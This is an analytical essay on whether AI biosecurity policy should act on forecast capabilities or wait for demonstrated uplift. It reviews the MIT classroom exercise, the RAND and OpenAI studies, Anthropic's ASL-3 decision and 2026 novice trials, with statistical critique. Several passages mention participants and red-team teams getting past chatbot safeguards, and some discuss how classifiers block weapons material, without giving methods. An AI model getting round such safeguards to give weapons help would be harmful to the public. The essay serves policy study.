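# Should AI biosecurity policy act on forecast capabilities or wait for demonstrated uplift?

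## The policy question and the warnings of 2023

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent dangerous biological agents from causing harm, whether by accident or by intent. Governments, laboratories and companies that sell biological materials have long shared this work. AI developers joined them around 2023, when chatbots became good enough at biology for researchers to ask whether they might help someone build a weapon. The same abilities help people develop vaccines and diagnose disease, so restricting harmful uses tends to hinder beneficial ones. No AI-enabled biological attack had taken place by early 2026, when Transformer, an AI policy publication, published its explainer *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Policymakers therefore have to estimate the danger from tests, trends and expert judgement. Some want safeguards and rules now, while others first want evidence that AI adds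 real danger beyond what the internet and existing expertise already offer.

### Uplift and the two rules

Most of the argument turns on one quantity, uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would have had anyway. For a task that people either complete or fail, it is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model and the usual resources) − P(success with the usual resources alone)

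Uplift is the harder term to apply. A chatbot may explain a laboratory method perfectly and still give no uplift to a reader who would have found an equally good explanation in a textbook. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes uplift studies as comparisons between people who have an AI system and people who have only baseline resources, such as internet access.

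Uplift is one factor in marginal risk, the danger that a technology adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. Marginal risk depends roughly on how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model raises each attacker's chance of success (the uplift), and how much harm a successful attack would do. Even a small uplift matters a great deal if one success could kill millions, but a large one adds little danger if nobody attempts an attack. People who accept the same experimental result can therefore disagree about the risk because they estimate the number of attackers or the harm differently.

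Policymakers need a default rule while the uplift is unknown. Under the precautionary rule, developers and governments add safeguards when they forecast dangerous uplift or cannot rule it out. Under the evidence-first rule, they restrict AI models only once someone has shown that the models increase the danger.

Suppose a company finishes a new chatbot that beats most specialists on written tests of working out why a laboratory experiment failed. Nobody has yet checked whether beginners who use it get further in the lab than beginners with a search engine. Under the precautionary rule, the company releases the chatbot with filters that block some biology questions, runs a trial to find out, and loosens the filters if beginners do no better with the chatbot. Under the evidence-first rule, it releases the chatbot without those filters, runs the same trial, and adds them if beginners do better.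 The company has the same evidence in both cases, so the rules differ in what the public can do with the chatbot until the trial ends.

A company that restricts its chatbot before anyone has shown it to be dangerous will have turned away students and vaccine researchers for months without need if the chatbot proves harmless, while a company that waits for proof will have given out dangerous help during those months if it proves dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this choice in 2025. It added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary decision" because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

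The evidence-first rule applies only to AI models, and its supporters often favour strict controls elsewhere. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 newsletter essay that opposes regulating models to reduce biological risk, recommends mandatory synthesis screening (checks by DNA and RNA suppliers on who their customers are and what they order), identity checks at automated laboratories, and export controls on synthesis machines. It argues for regulating these physical steps because specialised equipment is easier to control than software.

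### Chatbots and biological design tools

"AI" here covers two kinds of system that pose different risks. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn mainly from ordinary text. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and produce or evaluate biological designs. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, drew this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He argues that chatbots lower the barriers to misuse by giving more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools raise the ceiling on the harm that skilled people could do. If both were widely used, more people could cause harm more severe than is possible now.

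The worry about chatbots starts from the old observation that people able to make a biological weapon have rarely wanted to. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer, yet attacks are extremely rare. A tool that gave the skill to people who already had the motive would remove some of the protection that comes from the two rarely occurring together.

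How much skill a chatbot can pass on depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory ability that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot may be unable to teach muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, but can supply knowledge scattered across several specialities and the small adjustments to a procedure that scientists could describe but seldom do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed commuters with nerve gas in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist was a trained virologist and had the relevant written procedures, but he could not make a key step work. Sandbrink suggests that an assistant able to troubleshoot might have helped him. This is conjecture about one man, but troubleshooting is the kind of help that an experiment would have to measure.

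Design tools raise the separate question of whether experts could make something that does not exist in nature. Researchers have already used one such model to generate the genome of a substantially altered virus, although Bengio and colleagues stress that the virus infects bacteria, not people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source. In another survey they cite, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

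Evidence about chatbots cannot settle how dangerous design tools are, because chatbot trials test different users on a different kind of task. A chatbot trial recruits beginners, gives some of them a search engine and others a model, and records how far each group gets with a known procedure. The typical user of a design tool is a trained biologist, so a fair trial would compare the tool with the software and methods that a good laboratory already has. It would also have no standard procedure to score against, because the outcome of interest is something nobody has made before. Whether beginners gain a lot from a chatbot or nothing, the result would not show whether design tools let experts design worse pathogens.

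Remedies differ too. A handful of companies run the leading chatbots on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and close accounts, whereas many design tools come from university groups that publish them openly.

The boundary between chatbots and design tools is becoming less clear. AI agents, which carry out chains of actions on a user's behalf, can now operate design tools and explain the output in plain language. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little research on how much this helps inexpert users. If studies find that it helps a lot, evidence about chatbots will also become relevant to design tools.

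### The MIT classroom exercise

Much of the early alarm about chatbots traces back to a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and prominent voice on pandemic risk, conceived the exercise, which was part of a course called "Safeguarding the Future". Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three to four to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Anyone with graduate-level scientific training sat out. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots.

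After 60 minutes, the groups reported that the chatbots had named pathogens that specialists regard as pandemic threats and outlined how someone might obtain them, mostly without refusing. Soice and colleagues concluded from these reports that once scientists credibly identified a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, chatbots would put it within reach of many more people, including some who had hardly any training in a laboratory. They conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably lead a non-expert through the whole process. They asked for outside testing of new models larger than GPT-3, removal of the most dangerous publications from training data (under 1% of papers in PubMed, by their preliminary estimate), and universal synthesis screening.

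The exercise could not measure uplift because no group worked with the internet alone. The published result is consistent with no uplift on this task, if such a group would have produced the same answers in the same hour, and with large uplift, if it would have produced nothing. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so nobody can tell how much of a group's answers came from the chatbot. They had heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, which presumably helped them ask good questions. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the exercise tested whether participants could gather information but not whether a beginner could act on it.

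The paper acknowledges most of these limitations. Its methods section calls the work a "qualitative classroom exercise", without pre-registration or detailed records, and explains that the results seemed worrying enough to publish anyway. Sandbrink pointed out the lack of an internet-only group the same year and called for controlled studies, the first of which appeared in early 2024. The exercise did show that chatbot safeguards in 2023 were weak and that students with no background in biology could get past them within an hour. An advocate of the precautionary rule could reasonably treat that as grounds for better safeguards, while an advocate of the evidence-first rule could reasonably answer that weak safeguards matter only if what they block is dangerous.

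### Amodei's forecast

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study with biosecurity experts of whether AI could supply the hard steps in biological weapons production that people cannot look up on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers and governments put guardrails in place.

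The extrapolation rested on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. Amodei concluded that lawmakers should aim at where the technology would be in two to three years, and asked that models be required to pass safety tests before release.

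Growth in computing does not by itself determine how much practical help a beginner gets with biology, and this is the forecast's weak point. Anthropic's own study might have supplied the missing evidence, but Amodei described the findings to the senators only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings for the rest. Hyperdimensional objected that the public deserved to know more before accepting rules with such large effects on open-source AI and on science, and doubted that a model trained on internet data would add much to what was already online. There are good security reasons to keep such findings private, but outsiders then have to take the forecast on trust.

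To its credit, that forecast specified a window, from July 2025 to July 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Those ratios don't show the starting likelihood, since a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% are both a tripling. He added that models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a technical degree outside biology through the entire process. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay, he still placed the danger in the near future, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" those that AI had already created in cybersecurity.

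Outside evidence also suggests that models are improving but still have limits. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that mid-2025 models often gave beginners wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

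Amodei was right about the direction but, on the public evidence, early about the date, because nobody has shown that a model can fill in all the missing pieces for a beginner. The absence of an attack is only weak evidence against his forecast. He spoke of a substantial risk, which can be a correct estimate even if the event does not occur. He also made the forecast conditional on missing guardrails, which the leading companies then built. A firmer verdict would be possible if he had named a test in 2023 that models should pass by 2026.

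### The evidence dilemma

AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls this predicament the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and more than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report recommends no policy.

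Premature rules can tie up inspectors and companies in the wrong tests, and they tend to stay in force. Amodei has since come to share some of this concern. He later wrote that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of imposing pointless requirements while missing the real dangers, and that disclosure rules had been the right choice for the time. That view is in tension with his July 2023 call for the Senate to make tests mandatory. He now thinks the time for binding tests has come.

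On biology, Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence of capability but "mixed" evidence of real-world uplift. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that soon went out of date. A more recent study found that models helped substantially on stand-in tasks compared with internet access alone. Bengio and colleagues also note that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the work itself as serious obstacles.

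More research will only partly reduce this uncertainty. A study in which volunteers attempted the dangerous tasks themselves could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, so researchers measure progress on harmless tasks that resemble them. Historical data also help little. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Requiring conclusive proof therefore means, in practice, waiting for an attack, so a workable evidence-first rule has to specify what weaker evidence would be enough.

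The risk of waiting also depends on whether a developer can restrict a model after releasing it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a filter the same week a trial finds uplift. But anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall those copies. Most biological design tools are already open-weight.

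## The RAND and OpenAI experiments of 2024

Two studies from January 2024 included the internet-only group that the MIT exercise had lacked. The first came from RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, and the second from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a chatbot. Opponents of restrictions on AI models soon cited both studies, but the RAND study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the OpenAI study may have found one.

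### RAND's planning exercise

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked researchers to play attackers. Each of twelve three-person teams received one of four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a foreign terrorist faction or a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Both chatbots dated from summer 2023, and RAND did not identify them. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

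Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biological score by its operational score and took the square root. This method penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scored 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, less than the 3 given to a plan that scored 3 on both.

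Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 lower than the 3.52 average for internet-only teams. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A averaged 3.64 and those using LLM B averaged 2.96, but neither average was significantly different from that of the internet-only teams. The best of the twelve plans scored 5.11, below the "satisfactory" band, which starts at 7.

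The chat logs and interviews help explain the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely but in small pieces, and its users lost time checking its answers. One LLM B team said it had got the information it needed but received the lowest score of the twelve.

RAND also ran three extra teams on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among all fifteen. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting past chatbot safeguards, scored highest of all, at 5.24. That score is somewhat inflated, because only four judges assessed the plan and they skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. According to Mouton and colleagues, the team succeeded by reading the scientific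 literature carefully and got hardly any help from the chatbot. They concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

The two inexperienced teams, both of which had a chatbot, most resemble the people Amodei and others worried about. Their low scores show that a 2023 chatbot did not turn beginners into competent planners. But RAND ran no inexperienced team without a chatbot, so the scores do not show whether it helped them.

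Mouton and colleagues also suggest that biological attacks may be very hard to plan, with or without a model. They cite a database that records 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. They mistakenly give this share as 0.0001 percent, when it is about 0.017 percent, or one attack in 5,800. Biological attacks are rare on either figure, but anyone who uses the printed percentage as a base rate will underestimate their frequency by a factor of about 170.

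### What twelve teams could detect

RAND's figures allow a reader to work out how large a benefit the study could have missed. The report gives a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance variation between teams is likely to shift the difference). The standard error is therefore 0.22 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.45 points. In an ordinary two-sample test with ten degrees of freedom, which is about right for twelve teams, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.23 standard errors either way:

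−0.22 ± (2.23 × 0.45) ≈ −1.2 to +0.8

The RAND results are compatible with chatbots making plans anywhere from more than a point worse to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3. On RAND's scale, a 3 has significant flaws that need substantial revision and a 4 has multiple flaws that need more work, so the average plan would still have been bad. The low scores in every group are better evidence of safety in 2023 than the lack of a difference between the groups.

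Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, which is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If a chatbot's true benefit were exactly 1.0, the observed difference would fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. The power was therefore only about 50%, whereas researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. They add that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. That looks optimistic, because ten times as many teams would reduce the standard error only to about 0.14.

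Mouton and colleagues acknowledge these limits in the report, writing, "Our results do not and could not disprove the existence of risk." They conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but add that the research "did not measure the distance" between what those models could do and what such planning requires. The next generation of models might have closed the gap, or no chatbot might ever close it.

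In RAND's newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) said more simply that existing models could not help to plan a biological attack, and that this suggested they "do not increase the operational risk". The comparison of scores cannot support a statement that firm. The chat logs give it some support, since the researchers read them all and found no output that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet, though this was their judgement rather than a measurement.

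### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. Fifty participants had biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 had the internet and GPT-4, then the company's best model. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan.

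The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI judged that version too sensitive to give to the students, who used the standard model with its safeguards.

Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Accuracy, on a ten-point scale, measured whether an answer included the key steps. It was 0.88 points higher for experts with the model than for experts without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness, which measured detail, was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI warned that the completeness scores might partly reflect the length of chatbot answers, because people searching the web do not write down everything they find. Participants with GPT-4 were not faster or more inventive, and did not find the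 tasks easier.

None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and called it inconclusive.

### The dispute over the correction

By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. A single test therefore has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the risk grows as researchers run more tests. OpenAI ran a great many: it compared the groups on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students. The accuracy scores alone gave ten comparisons. If ten tests are independent and the model has no effect, the probability of at least one false alarm is

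1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, removes this problem by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce it less than 0.5% of the time. But the correction also makes the study more likely to miss real effects, especially with only 25 people in each group.

OpenAI states in a footnote to the results that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had needed no correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It does not specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

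Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, thought OpenAI should have led with the footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher without a particular hypothesis tries many comparisons and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI, he said, had an obvious question from the start, whether a chatbot makes people more accurate, and one test would have answered it. He thought the company had understated the danger, probably by accident.

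Marcus has a good case for treating accuracy as the main outcome, since it most directly measures what the study set out to learn. But OpenAI listed accuracy as one of five outcomes and did not present it as the main one, and corrections for multiple comparisons guard against choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. Researchers can avoid this dispute by naming a single main outcome before they collect data, and Marcus asked for a larger repeat of the study on those terms. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and so make it easier to call a gain significant than the more usual two-sided tests do.

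Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the abler experts happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would have led on every task. He also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. With only five high scorers, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group by chance about one time in six.

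Unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped experts write somewhat more accurate answers. Although the results were not statistically significant, OpenAI took them to indicate that this research version may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. Nobody knows whether a gain of 0.88 points would matter to a real attacker, and OpenAI said it could not tell how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

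The company also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. It had designed the study as a "tripwire" to show when a model needed more caution, and for that purpose, it wrote, "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives".

Much like the evidence-first rule, a significance test assumes that the model has no effect until the data show otherwise. Someone who follows the precautionary rule would ask instead whether the data rule out a dangerous gain. To answer that, researchers must first set a threshold for how large a gain would be dangerous, and neither study specified one.

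### Why the two results differed

RAND found a small loss and OpenAI found a small gain, but the results do not contradict each other. The students' gain of 0.25 points in OpenAI's study is well inside RAND's interval, and the experts' gain of 0.88 is just outside it. This comparison is rough because the studies used different scales. Their designs also differed in ways that could have affected the results.

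Refusals may have mattered most. RAND's teams went back to Google when LLM A refused to answer, and OpenAI's students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards. OpenAI's experts had an unrestricted model, so their larger gain could have come from the model or from their training, which helped them ask better questions. OpenAI did not give the unrestricted model to any students or the standard one to any experts, so its data cannot separate the two explanations. If the unrestricted model explains the gain, safeguards were limiting how much chatbots helped in 2023, and an open-weight model of similar ability would have been more dangerous because users can remove its safeguards. If training explains it, chatbots of that generation mainly helped people who already knew biology.

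Time and teamwork may also have affected the results. Over seven weeks, a team of three with only the internet can find most of what a chatbot would have told it on the first day, and its members can fill gaps in one another's knowledge. Someone working alone for a few hours has more to gain from a chatbot. But time pressure cannot have been severe in OpenAI's study, because the median participant finished in about three hours and only two of the hundred ran out of time.

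RAND's open-ended exercise was closer to what a real group of attackers would do, but each three-person team produced only one score. OpenAI got five scores from every participant and could grade responses against fixed answers, but it tested isolated questions, so participants didn't have to combine their answers into a plan.

Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations had overstated their findings. RAND had tested the ability to write a plan and OpenAI the ability to find information, yet both described their results in terms of attacks or the creation of threats. He also argued that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

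Walsh also thought that the scoring discarded useful information. Two of RAND's plans could receive the same low score for different reasons, and comparing those reasons might have shown where safeguards would do most good. In OpenAI's study, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, however accurate they were. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would stop a real attempt, which is fair, but the rule could also hide real help with the later steps. Walsh criticised RAND for not naming its models, since other researchers could not check whether the result held for a different chatbot. He added that readers will suspect a conflict of interest when companies fund tests of their own products, but that independent researchers often cannot get the unreleased or unrestricted versions that most need testing.

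### How each side used the results

Within weeks, commentators had begun to drop the cautious wording of both studies. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the OpenAI result a "welcome antidote" to alarmism and said that GPT-4 gave people no more information than a web search. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) reported a more suspicious view, that OpenAI was under pressure from lawmakers and so had reason to play down the danger.

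Researchers who favoured waiting for evidence cited the studies more carefully. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which argues for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, cited both in a footnote as finding that language models do "not significantly increase" access to the information an attack requires. This is accurate if "significantly" is meant statistically, but many readers will take it to mean "by much", and OpenAI's study did not establish that any increase was small.

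Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, including these two and the MIT exercise, and concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns. They rightly noted that information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. However, their summary inaccurately states that every study with an internet-only comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. RAND found a decrease, and they acknowledged that nobody could tell whether the "minor uplift" Anthropic had reported for Claude 3 was significant.

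Meta relied on a similar trial when it released its Llama 3 models as open-weight in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama 3 as well. Meta had run a preliminary study to check that the sample was large enough. The main trial found no significant uplift, and after consulting specialists, Meta judged that releasing the models was low-risk. Meta had more to lose than OpenAI did from missing a danger, because it could not recall Llama 3 after release.

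Supporters of precaution mostly accepted that 2023 chatbots had added little risk and based their case on what would come next. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agreed that those chatbots had not significantly raised the risk, but warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If developers compare each new model only with the technology already in use, each one can look harmless while the total risk grows. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would avoid this. Brent and McKelvey (2025), both RAND researchers, departed from RAND's 2024 conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing from examples that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

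Neither 2024 study can settle how much current models help. Both tested chatbots from 2023, which developers have since replaced. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices using newer models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with the internet alone. Neither 2024 study involved laboratory work. Sample size has also remained a problem. Even with about 150 participants, the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on its main sequence of tasks.

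## Safeguards adopted before proof, and what later trials found

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to release their 2025 models before anyone had published a large trial of them. Both companies set capability thresholds in advance and require stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In 2025, each company applied its stronger safeguards to a model without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

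### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy requires these protections when a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold, or when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* also gives a practical reason for acting early, which was to test and refine the protections before they were needed. The company said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

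Part of the evidence came from a small trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, 2.53 times as high. Every participant still made errors that the graders considered critical.

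Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 fell within the acceptable range, but the company judged the result too close to rule out danger. That was the right reading, given how few people took part. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points for each group. If those figures are standard deviations, which is the interpretation that makes the trial most precise, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. The threshold of 5 was less useful because no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

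Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign that a model needed ASL-3. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

Before ASL-3, Anthropic had relied largely on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. Under ASL-3, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check both the user's messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers target sustained help with a whole project, not single facts that are already easy to look up. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, protect the model's parameters from theft.

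### OpenAI's "High" designation

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* set out plans for models that the company expected to reach "High" capability, meaning they could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. A policymaker could agree with that and still wait for demonstrated uplift before acting, but OpenAI did not wait for such evidence. It was adding safeguards while still planning laboratory studies of how much novices gained.

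OpenAI applied the designation on 17 July to ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and describes the decision as precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same designation and acknowledges the same lack of definitive evidence.

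Test scores do not seem to have driven the change. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, the new model performed about as well as the older o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, and in June OpenAI had still placed o3 below High. The analysis adds that OpenAI was for the first time calling a model safe because of its safeguards, not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. Outsiders then have to judge whether the safeguards work, which is harder than checking a score.

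OpenAI's policy prohibits releasing a High model until the company is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Its models give the general public broad explanations of sensitive biology but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. Sandbrink thought help with troubleshooting might have mattered to Aum Shinrikyo, but an honest student with a failed experiment would ask for the same help. Monitors block suspicious answers, and human reviewers can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, notify the police. Early versions of these measures were already running on o3, so the High designation mainly made existing measures a condition of release.

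### Two trials of mid-2025 models

Two research groups published much larger tests of that generation of models in February 2026. In one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without chatbots and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone worked alone, without written procedures or a list of the right materials, on harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

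Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Nine successes were too few for this comparison to detect much, so Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under that model, the probability of some benefit was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, because they added it after completion rates turned out to be low.

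The chatbot group did better more consistently on partial progress. The researchers recorded 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial was too short to show whether that happens.

Zhang and colleagues tested novices at a computer on eight sets of biology questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having chatbots and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long problem each under one of the two conditions. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours. Chatbots raised accuracy 4.16-fold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets, using the internet but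 no AI and working fairly quickly, with 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with chatbots beat them on three of the four.

### Why the results diverged

Newer models cannot explain the difference, because both groups used models from around the middle of 2025. The two intervals do not overlap, since one ends at 2.62 and the other starts at 2.63, but one is for the chance of completing a physical task and the other is for the accuracy of an answer.

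Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better on written questions than novices who used them, so a novice could score well just by passing on the model's answer. In the laboratory, the novice still had to do the work. Mistakes there also mattered more than the single mark lost for a wrong exam answer, because a wrong material can spoil every later step. On a DNA cloning task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials. People with chatbots sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were about equally likely to request the right ones.

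Scoring probably widened the gap too. One of the eight question sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test on which o3 had outperformed 94% of specialists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 expert virologists. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each question lists several statements, and a person scores only by choosing every true one and no false one. Experts averaged 22.1%. This all-or-nothing marking magnifies modest differences in knowledge. Suppose that a question has five statements and that a chatbot raises a novice's accuracy on each from 60% to 80%. The chance of a fully correct answer then goes from

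0.6⁵ ≈ 8% to 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

which is a fourfold gain from knowing a third more. Some of the other question sets used different scoring, so this accounts for only part of the 4.16.

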